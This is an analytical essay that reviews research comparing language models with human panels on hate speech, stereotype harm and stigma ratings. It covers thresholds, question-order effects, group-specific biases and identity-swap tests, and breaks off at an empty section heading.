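Sachdeva and Boudol first built a new scale from the nine models' ratings of 5,990 comments, without using the human ratings. The order of comments on this scale matched the order on the human one with a ρ of 0.916. The test was fairly easy, because the corpus has many very hateful and very friendly comments, which any competent rater can tell apart, and because at least three quarters of the human raters had agreed on the target of each comment used. The figure is also for nine models pooled together, so a single model could do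 worse.

The nine models rated the 70 reference comments, with comment scores and question difficulties fixed at the human values so that the models' thresholds could be compared with people's. All nine models had lower thresholds than the median person, so they call a comment hateful more readily.

The table gives each model's threshold and its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. The last column converts the threshold into the probability that the model chooses the more hateful of two neighbouring answers when a rater with a threshold of 0 has an even chance of choosing it.

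| Model | Threshold | Capability index | Chance of the more hateful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 47.9 | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 57.2 | 56% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 41.9 | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 46.8 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 46.5 | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 51.5 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 38.6 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 33.3 | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 14.5 | 78% |

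GPT-5.4 differs so little from human panels in how readily it calls a comment hateful that the gap is hardly worth correcting. Llama does so much more readily than people do, and a moderator who replaced a human panel with it would see many more comments flagged.

One model falling below the median person would be unremarkable, since half of all people do. But if nine raters were drawn at random from the human range, the chance of all nine falling below the median would be 1 in 512. Although the models are not independent draws, because their developers train them on similar text with similar methods, this looks like a real tendency and not luck.

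Part of this tendency could come from the prompt, which opens by calling the model "a tool for identifying and characterizing hate speech" and may well lead it to look for hate speech. The prompt does add that a comment may contain none, and Sachdeva and Boudol acknowledge that other wordings could shift the results. They tested one variation, asking each question in a separate prompt instead of all ten together. The models kept roughly the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.854), but MiniMax M2.5 moved from −0.40 to −1.03. The general finding is therefore more reliable than the exact number for any one model.

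### More capable models flag less

Sachdeva and Boudol repeated the threshold measurement with 33 models. Thresholds rose with the capability index (Pearson r = 0.52), so more capable models tended to be closer to people. Capability accounts for about a quarter of the variation in thresholds (r² = 0.27). Models from the same company often differed a great deal.

They offer three possible explanations: developers may have changed how they train models after the initial training on text prediction, more of the recent models write out reasoning before they answer, or more capable models may be better at fine distinctions. The data cannot separate these because newer models tend to combine all three. I would be wary of extrapolating the line to the models of late 2026, partly because of the evidence on newer Claude models below.

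### Broad about "hate speech", strict about genocide

The models' thresholds are generally low, but they vary by question. When Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of model and question, 30 of the 90 terms were significant. On the question that asks outright about hate speech, all nine models flagged even more readily than their general thresholds predict. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, they mostly flagged less readily than predicted.

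The average threshold of the nine models is −0.56, so by the arithmetic of the worked case they should call the comment about the immigrant and the language dehumanising about 76% of the time. But Sachdeva and Boudol discuss what appears to be the same comment, and report that 65.2% of the people who rated it found it dehumanising, compared with only two of nine models (22.2%). Another comment describes violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models called it violent, but 75% of the people also called it genocidal, compared with 11% of the models.

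Sachdeva and Boudol conclude that models read the gravest questions more literally. This description is fair, and reading literally isn't obviously a fault. The genocide question asks about a call for "the deliberate killing of a large group of people", and a comment can be vile and violent without making such a call. They also found that models tend to label a comment hate speech wherever negative language appears close to the name of a group. They suspect that safety training causes this, but did not test it.

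People flagged hate speech less often than the models did even though they were given a broader definition, which makes the result a little more striking. The question given to people added that any slur counts as hate speech, even if the target does not belong to the group the slur refers to. The models' prompt omitted this sentence.

None of this can be detected from how closely the models agree with each other. For five of the ten questions, the table shows Krippendorff's alpha for the people and for the models, and the average weighted kappa between each model and the median human answer.

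| Question | Agreement among people | Agreement among models | Models with the human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Violence | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Genocide | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Dehumanisation | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Hate speech | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The models match people least on the hate speech question, yet they agree with one another on it more than on almost any of the other nine. A researcher who took agreement among three models as proof of accuracy would therefore be most wrong on this question, which matters most to a moderator.

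These human figures are higher than the corpus-wide ones because they come from the 70 reference comments, which the researchers chose for their clarity. Less clear comments could produce larger or different gaps between models and people.

### Answers out of order

The models also used the five answers oddly on the most serious questions, those about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The steps τ should rise from one answer to the next, so that a comment must be worse to get "strongly agree" than "agree". The steps had no overall order on these questions, though they did rise for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack.

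Steps can be out of order simply because a middle category is rarely used, so the statistic does not mean that the models treat "agree" as stronger than "strongly agree". Linacre (1999), in *Category Disordering vs. Threshold Disordering*, gives the example of a building where about 100 people work. Someone counts the occupants every ten minutes and records "fewer than 100", "exactly 100" or "more than 100". "Exactly 100" belongs in the middle, but it hardly ever occurs, and this alone puts the steps out of order.

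Winsteps' *Disordered Rasch-Andrich thresholds*, a help page for the software that both hate speech studies used, shows how category counts affect the steps. Each step is roughly the natural logarithm of the count in the lower category divided by the count in the next one up. If 1,000 cases are split into 500 in the lowest of three categories, 490 in the middle and 10 at the top, the steps are ln(500/490) ≈ 0 and ln(490/10) ≈ 3.9, so they rise. If the last two counts are swapped, the steps are ln(500/10) ≈ 3.9 and ln(10/490) ≈ −3.9, so they fall even though nobody has misunderstood the categories.

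The models therefore most likely rarely chose the middle options on these questions and switched from one end of the scale to the other. That would be sensible, because a comment either calls for mass killing or doesn't, and "neither disagree nor agree" is a strange answer. It would also explain how the models could agree so well about violence, since raters who all switch at the same comments agree with one another. One could test whether any answers really were in the wrong order by checking whether comments that got "agree" have higher average scores than those that got "neither". Sachdeva and Boudol report the steps but not these averages.

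They treat the disorder as a sign that the answer scale needs repair. Specialists dispute this, as Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012) describe in *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy*. Under either view, if a model treats a five-step question as a yes/no question, the researcher should merge the answers, as Kennedy and colleagues did for people, because averaging the raw numbers would give a false impression of precision.

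### Reversing the questions

The ten questions normally start with sentiment and build up to more serious ones. Sachdeva and Boudol also ran them in reverse, with genocide first and sentiment near the end. Most models flagged less in this order. The change was significant for four of the nine models: Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. These four also have the lowest capability scores.

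The study reports the change as an odds ratio, which ranged from 1.31 for MiniMax to 1.84 for GPT-OSS. Suppose GPT-OSS has an even chance, or odds of 1 to 1, of moving up from "agree" to "strongly agree" in the normal order. Reversing the questions divides those odds by 1.84, which leaves 0.54 to 1, a probability of about 35% (0.54/1.54). The odds nearly halve but the probability does not, so the study is speaking loosely when it describes the model as "half as likely" to move up. For MiniMax, the same even chance falls to about 43%.

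An odds ratio of 1.84 is a shift of 0.61 on the threshold scale, which would move GPT-OSS from −0.76 to about −0.15, close to GPT-5.4's threshold in the normal order. Question order can therefore matter as much as the choice between these two models.

The test has two weaknesses. The reversed prompt also dropped the example about comparing people to an animal, so question order was not the only change. And Sachdeva and Boudol did not test the reversed order on people, who may well be sensitive to it too. Anyone comparing model scores with the human scale should at least keep the questions in the order the human raters saw.

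### Thresholds for different target groups

A rater with an ordinary overall threshold can still be quick to flag comments about one group and slow to flag comments about another. To look for this, Sachdeva and Boudol used the 5,990 comments and added a term for each pairing of nine models and 14 target groups. An odds ratio above 1 means that a comment about that group must be worse before the model flags it, and a ratio below 1 means that the model flags milder comments. Each comment keeps its human score, so the comparison accounts for comments about some groups being worse than comments about others.

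Of the 126 terms, 82 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce only about 13, even at the 10% level, the loosest the study marks. With this many ratings, even a small difference can be significant, so the effect is widespread but not necessarily large.

Every model had a ratio below 1 for comments about Muslims, and most did for comments about Jews. Ratios for comments about gay people were generally above 1, so the models let more of them through. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds, while the less capable ones all had lower thresholds. Llama and Grok varied most from group to group. A single correction to a model's cut-off would therefore leave some groups with more protection than the panel gives them and others with less.

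The panel's ratings are not necessarily correct. According to Sachdeva and colleagues, over 80% of the annotators were White and 42% were Christian, while Muslims were among the smallest religious groups. Annotators tend to rate speech against their own groups as more hateful. The models may therefore flag comments about Muslims too readily, or their readiness may partly make up for the small number of Muslims on the panel.

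### Other comments and other languages

All these results come from one 2019 corpus that is mostly English and American. Each model rated each comment only once, so the study does not measure how much a model's answers vary from run to run, though this variation should mostly average out over thousands of comments.

Two other studies in English also found that models flagged more than people did. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5-mini relabelled *HateBench*, a collection of model-written texts with human labels. It changed 748 labels from non-hate to hate and 270 from hate to non-hate. According to the original labels, about 18% of the texts it flagged were not hateful, and it missed about 8% of the hateful texts.

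Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, found a larger gap on 1.25 million comments from news sites. They asked models the same question that crowd workers had answered, which was about toxicity, a broader notion than hate. In 7.6% of cases, at least half of a comment's raters called it toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22% of comments, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a smaller sample. Sonnet is the more capable model, but its flag rate was no closer to the human rate.

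A majority vote smooths out individual false alarms, so it is a demanding standard for a single rater. Yue and Vance therefore compared individual people's ratings with the majority vote of the other raters. Individual people wrongly called 6% of non-toxic comments without the word "you" toxic, and Haiku 12%. For non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words, the rates were 10% for people and 51% for Haiku. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

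Raising the cut-off does not solve this. When Yue and Vance made seven models flag as many comments as the crowd did, all seven still flagged non-toxic comments full of "you" at least three times as often as those without it. Haiku had the same bias on conversations from Reddit and Gab that people had labelled for hate speech. A model can match the crowd's overall flag rate and still flag the wrong comments, mistaking direct address for an attack.

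The share of comments a model flags also depends on the form of the question. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 label 25,974 German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. It flagged 30.2% when asked one overall question, but 21.8% when asked two narrower ones, whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays the group negatively. People who answered the same two questions flagged 21.7% of a smaller set. These two rates are not directly comparable, because the human sample was enriched with comments that the one-question version had flagged. People would probably have flagged a smaller share of a random sample. Another model, Qwen3.5, flagged 30.6% with the two-question format, well above the human rate.

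Models are not always harsher than people. In StereoTales, they rated the harm of stereotypes slightly lower than people did. The sharpest contrast is in *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), where models missed on average about 37 of the 46 Bengali social media posts that people had marked as hateful. That is a very small number of posts, and the models could default to "No", an answer they also overused on other questions. Still, a miss rate of 80% is hard to reconcile with a universal tendency to over-flag, and a moderator working in Bengali has little reason to assume that a model will flag too much rather than too little.

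## For which groups do model scores depart from the panel's?

A model's average gap from a panel can hide uneven treatment of groups, of the kind Sachdeva and Boudol found in their nine models. Researchers can detect it by comparing the model with the panel separately for each group. They can also use an identity swap, giving the model the same sentence several times and changing only the group named.

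### Stereotypes rated for harm

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison with a panel. In the study, 23 models wrote roughly 650,000 stories of about 200 words each, in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as a low income, and one situation, such as a family dinner or a job interview. Three smaller models then read each story and recorded what else it revealed about the character, across 19 attributes, such as age and housing.

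Le Jeune and colleagues found 1,580 pairs of traits that occurred together unusually often. They counted a pair if the link was statistically significant and the second trait was at least twice as common in stories where the first was fixed as in stories generally. For example, characters who worked in business, finance or law were 8.8 times as likely to be Jewish as characters in general.

The raters saw the associations without the stories. A typical association was that characters with a low income had a basic education more often than characters with other incomes. Each of the 247 UK residents on the panel rated 50 associations, so each association received about eight ratings. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the association reinforces a harmful stereotype, and said separately whether they thought the pattern was common in real life. The 23 models answered the same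 questions three times for each association.

The scale runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", but it asks raters to score harm, not whether they believe the stereotype. The instructions told people to use their own idea of what is harmful, so some disagreement among them was expected.

### How closely the models matched the panel

After averaging, the models' ratings correlated with the panel's at r = 0.64 and ρ = 0.62, and were 0.11 points lower. Models gave the top score, 5, in 1.7% of their ratings, compared with 5.2% for people, but both gave a 1 about 14% of the time.

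Random error in the panel's averages limits how high the correlation can go, so 0.64 is better than it may look. People's ratings of a single association had a typical standard deviation of 1.00, so an average based on 7.9 ratings has a random error of about 1.00/√7.9, or 0.36. The panel's averages had a standard deviation of only 0.59 across all the associations, so chance accounts for over a third of their variance (0.36²/0.59² ≈ 0.37). By this rough calculation, even a rater who knew exactly what a very large panel would answer would correlate with these averages at only about √(1 − 0.37), or 0.79.

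No single model did as well as the average of all 23. Individual correlations ranged from 0.46 for Grok 4 to 0.59 for Qwen3.5 27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Averaging helps because it cancels errors that differ from model to model, though it cannot remove errors they all share.

The models differed far more in how high they rated the associations than in how well they ordered them. Le Jeune and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's ratings against the panel's. For an association that the panel rates 3, the fitted rating is 2.3 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 3.5 for GPT-5 Nano.

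### Which models agree with one another

Le Jeune and colleagues also classed an association as harmful if its median rating was at least 4. On this yes/no measure, according to their online summary, models agreed with the panel 77% of the time and with one another about 80% of the time. Agreement with the panel ranged from 61% for GPT-5 Nano to 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B.

These percentages favour lenient models, because the panel called only 118 of 784 associations harmful when the stories in all languages were pooled. Labelling every association benign would therefore match the panel on 85% of them, as often as the best models did. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano correlate almost equally with the panel (0.52 and 0.50), yet their agreement rates are 82% and 61%. GPT-5 Nano rates most associations as more harmful than people do, so it often labels associations harmful that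 the panel considered benign.

The table shows how often models from the same developer agreed with one another, averaged over all pairs, and how often each model agreed with the panel.

| Developer | Models | Agreement with one another | Agreement with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4 | 91% | 82% to 85% |
| Alibaba | 3 | 88% | 78% to 81% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 85% | 77% to 85% |
| Mistral | 2 | 79% | 67% to 74% |
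| OpenAI | 6 | 76% | 61% to 84% |

Google's models give nearly the same ratings as one another, but OpenAI's six models agree with one another less often than the average pair of models in the study. For instance, GPT-4o agrees with Google's Gemma 4 on 89% of associations but with GPT-5 Nano on only 65%.

Sharing a developer only partly explains why models cluster. Leniency matters too, because two models that rate almost everything benign will agree on most items, whoever made them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agrees 93% of the time with Gemma 4 but only 82% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6.

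Studies of other tasks also find that different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. The models chose the same wrong answer considerably more often than the third of the time expected by chance with three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each made forecasts on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

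Models from three companies may therefore not give three independent scores. In StereoTales too, models' ratings of the same association varied less than people's, with a typical standard deviation of 0.61 compared with 1.00.

### Low on income, high on gender

The average gap of −0.11 combines gaps in both directions. Le Jeune and colleagues calculated the gap for each attribute, counting an association under both of the attributes it links. Models rated harm significantly lower than the panel did for associations involving age, marital status, political orientation, education, living in a city or the country, employment, income, religion and immigration status. These gaps ranged from −0.13 to −0.31. Models rated harm higher than the panel did for associations involving gender (by 0.12) and whether a character is transgender or cisgender (by 0.15).

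None of these gaps is large on a five-point scale. The models are slightly lenient overall, with an average gap of −0.11, so a gap of −0.13 is close to what one would expect for any attribute. The largest negative gap is 0.20 points below that average, and the gap for gender is 0.23 points above it. The models' strictness about gender is therefore at least as unusual as their leniency about income or age.

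Google's models rated nearly every attribute lower than the panel did, in some cases by about a full point, while several of OpenAI's were close to the panel or above it. When Le Jeune and colleagues subtracted each rater's average, most of these differences disappeared. The pattern by attribute looked much the same for American, European and Chinese models, so it is not due to a few unusual models.

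This is harder to interpret for any particular group, because an attribute covers several groups. "Gender" includes the association of women with administrative jobs and of men with manual work, both of which the panel called harmful. The average for gender doesn't show whether models over-rate harm to women, to men or to both.

The results for religion are even harder to interpret, because many of the harmful associations in that category link Christians with little education. In English, the typical Christian character was a poor immigrant from Latin America, so some of what looks like a religious stereotype is about class and origin. The low ratings for religion are therefore compatible with the Rasch results, in which models readily flagged hostile comments about Muslims.

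The figure for transgender and cisgender characters deserves less weight than the others because it is based on few associations. The stories rarely state whether a character is transgender or cisgender.

### Is safety training the cause?

Le Jeune and colleagues blame how developers train models for safety. Fairness research has long focused on a few well-known kinds of bias, especially gender bias, and safety training has focused on the same ones. In their view, models have learned to react strongly to anything about gender but remain fairly insensitive to stereotypes about poverty or age. Models from different developers behave similarly, which fits this explanation because the developers draw on much the same research and tests.

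Religion does not fit well with the idea that models over-rate harm on subjects that bias researchers have long studied. Religious bias is one of those subjects, and one of the earlier projects that Le Jeune and colleagues compare with their own examined it alongside gender and race, yet models under-rated harm on religion. Sexual orientation is also a familiar subject, but Le Jeune and colleagues report clear over-rating only for gender and for transgender or cisgender status.

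The study also cannot separate the effects of safety training from those of the earlier training text, which is also similar across developers. Comparing the same models before and after safety training would be a more direct test. In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) concluded that "censorship-as-deployed" explains differences between models in detecting hate speech better than safety alignment in isolation does.

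The panel is another possible cause. A gap of −0.2 on income can mean that models underestimate the harm of stereotypes about poor people, or that British raters are especially alert to class. A view shared by the whole panel is a bigger concern here than the small number of ratings per association, because it would not average out over many associations as random errors mostly do.

Nearly 90% of the panel was White, and everyone lived in the UK. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a single country because they expected a worldwide panel to produce polarised ratings that would be hard to interpret. They acknowledge that the list of under-rated attributes probably depends on this choice.

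Other research gives good reason to consider who is on a panel. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) found widespread biases in people's hate speech ratings, and these biases varied with the group under attack. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) simulated content moderation by pools of people with different demographic mixes, such as 10% to 90% women. It measured how much toxicity each demographic group would perceive in the comments that remained, and found that gaps in representation led to unequal protection.

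The wording of the items may also have contributed. Few people say that "when urbanicity is urban, parental status is childless more often", and it is unclear how a rater should interpret it. The panel gave that association an average harm rating of 4.29, higher than the 3.86 it gave to the association of Jewish characters with business, finance and law. The difference could be due to chance, since each average has a random error of about 0.36. Even so, a model that gave the association between city-dwellers and childlessness a low harm score would count as underestimating harm, and many readers would agree with that low score.

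Models may also rate a pattern as harmless because it is true. People on low incomes have less schooling on average, and the instructions warned raters that a real pattern can still reinforce a harmful stereotype. If models follow that warning less well than people do, they will give low ratings to the associations that reflect real inequalities. One could check this by using the answers about real life to compare the gaps for associations that raters believe with the gaps for those they don't. Rewriting the associations as ordinary sentences and having a new panel rate them would test the effect of the wording.

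For now, safety training is a reasonable explanation for the high ratings on gender. It is less convincing for the low ratings on everything else, where a different panel or plainer wording might change the results.

### Writing what they would condemn

Each of the 23 models rated some of its own associations as harmful. By the panel's standard, the models produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful associations each, alongside about 200 benign ones, and more capable models did no better. All 23 models disproportionately gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts.

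A model could check its stories one at a time, approve every one, and still produce a stereotype. There is nothing wrong with a single story about a non-binary painter. The stereotype appears only when someone counts thousands of stories and finds that far too many of the non-binary characters are painters.

Showing a model the counted associations would avoid this problem only if the model then recognised the harm. Education, employment and income were among the attributes with the largest number of harmful associations, and models under-rated harm for all three. A developer who relied on a model to screen its own output would therefore miss the most harm on the attributes where harmful associations were most common.

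### Changing only the group's name

Associations about gender differ from associations about income in many ways besides the attribute. One set may be milder, more familiar or closer to the truth than the other, and any of these differences could affect a rating. An identity swap avoids this problem by changing only the group named in the sentence.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models from Chinese developers on HateCheck, a published set of 3,728 English sentences for testing hate speech detectors. It contains 421 templates that appear in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these templates, 325 are hateful and 96 are not, whichever group is named. The models labelled each sentence as hateful or not and gave a short reason.

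All four did very well by the usual standard. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, was between 0.953 and 0.966.

To find differences between groups, Wang and Song calculated an excess error for each one:

excess error for group g = average over templates of (error for g − average error for the other six groups)

An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If a model misses a hateful sentence about women but catches the same sentence about each of the other six groups, that template adds 1 to the sum for women. If it misses all seven versions, the template adds 0, because the sentence is hard whichever group it names.

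The table gives the excess errors in percentage points. Missed hate means calling a hateful sentence harmless, and a false alarm is the reverse.

| Model | Missed hate, women | Missed hate, immigrants | False alarms, women | False alarms, immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | +8.3 | +2.9 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek Flash | +4.4 | +0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.6 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 0.0 |
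| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +0.6 | −0.2 | +1.4 | +2.6 |

Three of the four models missed significantly more hate against women than against other groups. Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or nearly 10%, which implies a rate of about 1.5% for the other groups. Hy4 also missed significantly more hate against immigrants. No model missed significantly more hate against any of the other five groups. Wang and Song note that a 2021 study found the same weakness in much simpler classifiers.

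Without the swap, false alarms would overstate GLM's bias against Black people, because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs, which are terms of abuse that members of a group use among themselves, for only some of the groups. GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% for any other group, but reclaimed slurs made up 8 of its 13 false alarms about Black people. On the templates that all seven groups share, the excess shrinks to 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Flagging reclaimed slurs still penalises the people who use them, but it is a different fault from treating the same sentence differently depending on the group it names.

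### The reasons the models gave

For most of the missed sentences about women, Hy4's explanations treated the hostility as personal. One described "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of a specific individual. When the same sentence named trans people instead, the explanation described strong aversion to a group and classed the sentence as hate speech.

Wang and Song used fixed text patterns to search for this contrast. They counted a template if the model cited protected status for at least one other version but called the sentence about women personal or denied that it targeted a group. This happened in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women but caught for other groups, compared with 9 of 16 for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM. Hy4 tended to treat hostility towards immigrants as political opinion, for example when a sentence said that more immigrants in government would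 ruin the country.

The models' stated reasons may not be what produced their answers. The prompt listed the label before the reason, so the models may have generated reasons to fit labels they had already given. The reasons are still useful for diagnosis because they show a consistent difference in how the models describe identical sentences.

All four models misclassified the same 26 sentences. If their errors had been independent, all four would have misclassified only about three sentences in common. In 24 of the 26, the models wrongly flagged abuse of individuals, or of groups outside HateCheck's protected categories, as hate speech. One was "You are human garbage", which names no group. The models were therefore not applying a general rule that personal abuse falls outside hate speech.

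Adding a definition of hate speech to the prompt did not solve the problem. Wang and Song used HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. Neither fall was statistically significant, although the data are compatible with an improvement of about four points. The definition mentions national origin but not immigration. Adding it raised Hy4's excess for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and the model's output for some of the new misses included the explanation that immigrants were not on the list.

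Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer would not help much either, because the models' confidence in their wrong scores was about the same for statements about women as for statements about other groups.

StereoTales found that models rated harm on gender higher than people did, which is compatible with these results because the two studies test different things. A model can readily identify "women do administrative work" as a harmful stereotype and still read "women like you" as part of a private quarrel. The first is a textbook example of gender bias, while the second resembles what people say in arguments with someone they know.

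People may read such sentences as the models do. HateCheck's labels follow its own definition, and no panel rated the seven versions of each template side by side for this study. Many people might take a threat to murder "that woman" as a threat against one person, and a threat to murder "that trans person" as a hate crime. If so, the models would be reproducing a human habit, and replacing them with a panel would not remove it. All four models are Chinese, and the test sentences are artificial and in English, so the gap could be larger or smaller for other models or for real comments.

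A model's judgement can depend on the speaker's identity as well as the target's. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to a text, either stated outright or implied by dialect, and found that four models changed some of their hate speech labels. In the later version, Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025) report that the share of changed labels varied with the ethnicity and that larger models were more stable.

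### The same sentence in seven moderation systems

When a platform buys a moderation system, it also chooses which groups to protect most, usually without knowing it. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems using over 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems were four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), the dedicated moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hostile sentences, half of the form "All [group] are [insult]" and half of the form "Some [group] are [insult]", often followed by a call for exclusion or violence.

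The systems' average scores differed greatly. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mistral's moderation service gave the hostile sentences an average of 0.943, while Perspective gave them 0.514. Some of this difference has little to do with the groups, because the systems define their scores differently and a system that scores high does so for every group. Comparing the scores for two groups within each system, as this table does, is more informative. Mistral Large is missing because Fasching and Lelkes give no figure for it on Christians.

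| System | Christians | "Woke people" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.970 | 0.943 | 0.027 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.814 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.642 | 0.538 | 0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.588 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| Perspective API | 0.588 | 0.508 | 0.080 |

All six scored the same insults higher when they were aimed at Christians. The difference is negligible for Mistral's service and two fifths of the scale for OpenAI's.

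The category averages partly resemble the StereoTales pattern. Across the seven systems, hostile sentences averaged 0.82 for sexual orientation, 0.79 for race and 0.77 for gender, but only 0.58 for social class and 0.56 for education. The systems also disagreed most about education, class and special-interest groups. Religion averaged 0.74, nearer the top, which again suggests that the low ratings for religion in StereoTales have a separate cause.

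These averages do not show that the systems undervalue poor people. Fasching and Lelkes define hate speech as attacks on people for protected characteristics such as race or gender, and class is often not one of them. A low score for an insult to the unemployed may simply follow from that definition. The list of groups also included slurs, which raise scores in the categories that contain them.

The general language models gave both a score and a yes/no answer, so Fasching and Lelkes could work out the score at which each model began to label sentences hateful. This cut-off varied by group. For Mistral Large, it was about 0.4 for sentences about Christians and about 0.5 for sentences about Asians, so a sentence that scored 0.45 would usually be labelled hateful if it was about Christians but not if it was about Asians. The two moderation services each used the same cut-off for every group,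 about 0.63 for Mistral and 0.40 for OpenAI, but they still treated groups differently because their scores varied by group.

The services also differed on positive sentences. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive statements about members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them about 0.03. Sentences that praised Black people but used a slur for them scored between 0.855 and 0.998 with Claude and between 0.018 and 0.142 with OpenAI's service. Mistral's service evidently responds strongly to the name of the group, and OpenAI's to the sentiment of the whole sentence. Either tendency can lead to errors, because a slur can be hateful in a friendly sentence and a group's name can be harmless in an angry one.

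Work on more varied text found both kinds of error. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services for *Lost in Moderation*. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They missed hate that used coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and over-flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that challenged hate speech, and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people. A service can therefore remove a community's own posts while leaving up coded attacks on it.

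Fasching and Lelkes tested 2024 models, which developers have since replaced, so their exact scores are a poor guide to current products. They also had no human ratings, so their results show that the systems disagree about groups but not which system comes closest to people's ratings. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, where both work, they have been extending the study to compare the systems with human perceptions of hate speech.

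## What do models answer when asked for their own view of a group?

A rater can recognise prejudice in a sentence without sharing it, which is why Hinckley's hostile and friendly students could sort the same statements almost identically. So a researcher cannot safely infer a model's attitude to a group from how it scores statements, or predict its scores from its attitude.

Researchers ask language models agreement questions, such as whether one would let a person with schizophrenia marry into the family, even though a model has no family. They do this because people now turn to models for advice about patients, neighbours and job applicants, and a questionnaire is a quick way to look for prejudice that could affect that advice.

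Some stigma questionnaires measure personal stigma, with items such as "I would avoid a person with depression". Others measure perceived stigma, with items such as "Most people would avoid a person with depression". Agreeing with the second item is a claim about society that may well be true, and that a person with depression might make too.

### Ninety-three stigmas and six features

The largest set of human ratings of stigmatised groups comes from the psychologist John Pachankis and colleagues. In 2018 they published Americans' average ratings of 93 stigmas, including old age, autism, obesity, HIV and gang membership. Participants rated each stigma from 0 to 6 on the standard six features: visibility (how hard it is to conceal), course (how long it lasts), disruptiveness, appearance, origin (whether people seem to have brought it on themselves) and danger (including the risk of contagion).

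In *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2026) put these questions to three small open models: IBM's Granite 3.0-8B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They reworded each question as a classification task that defined every point on the scale, because the models gave more usable answers that way. Each model rated every stigma ten times on every feature, for a total of 5,580 answers per model, and the researchers averaged each set of ten ratings.

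Pearson correlations between the models' ratings and the human averages ranged from −0.284 to 0.689, depending on the model and the feature. Llama did best, with correlations of 0.689 for appearance and 0.632 for disruptiveness. On average, the models rated the stigmas as more dangerous, more disruptive and more visible than people did.

All three models' visibility ratings correlated negatively with people's, so the models tended to rate hidden stigmas as more visible than obvious ones. People rated wheelchair use 5.69 out of 6 for visibility, while the models averaged 2.8. People rated a past abortion 0.11, while Granite rated it 4.52. Gueorguieva and Caliskan suggest that models cannot reason about what a stigma physically looks like.

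A simpler possibility is that the models sometimes read the scale backwards. The original question is how easily people can conceal the condition, but 0 means "totally concealable" and 6 means "never". A rater who took a high number to mean "easily" would give using a wheelchair a low score and having had an abortion a high one. The models can't have done this consistently, because that would have produced strongly negative correlations, but doing it some of the time could produce weak correlations. Asking "How visible is this?" instead would show whether the models were misreading the scale.

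### From ratings to advice

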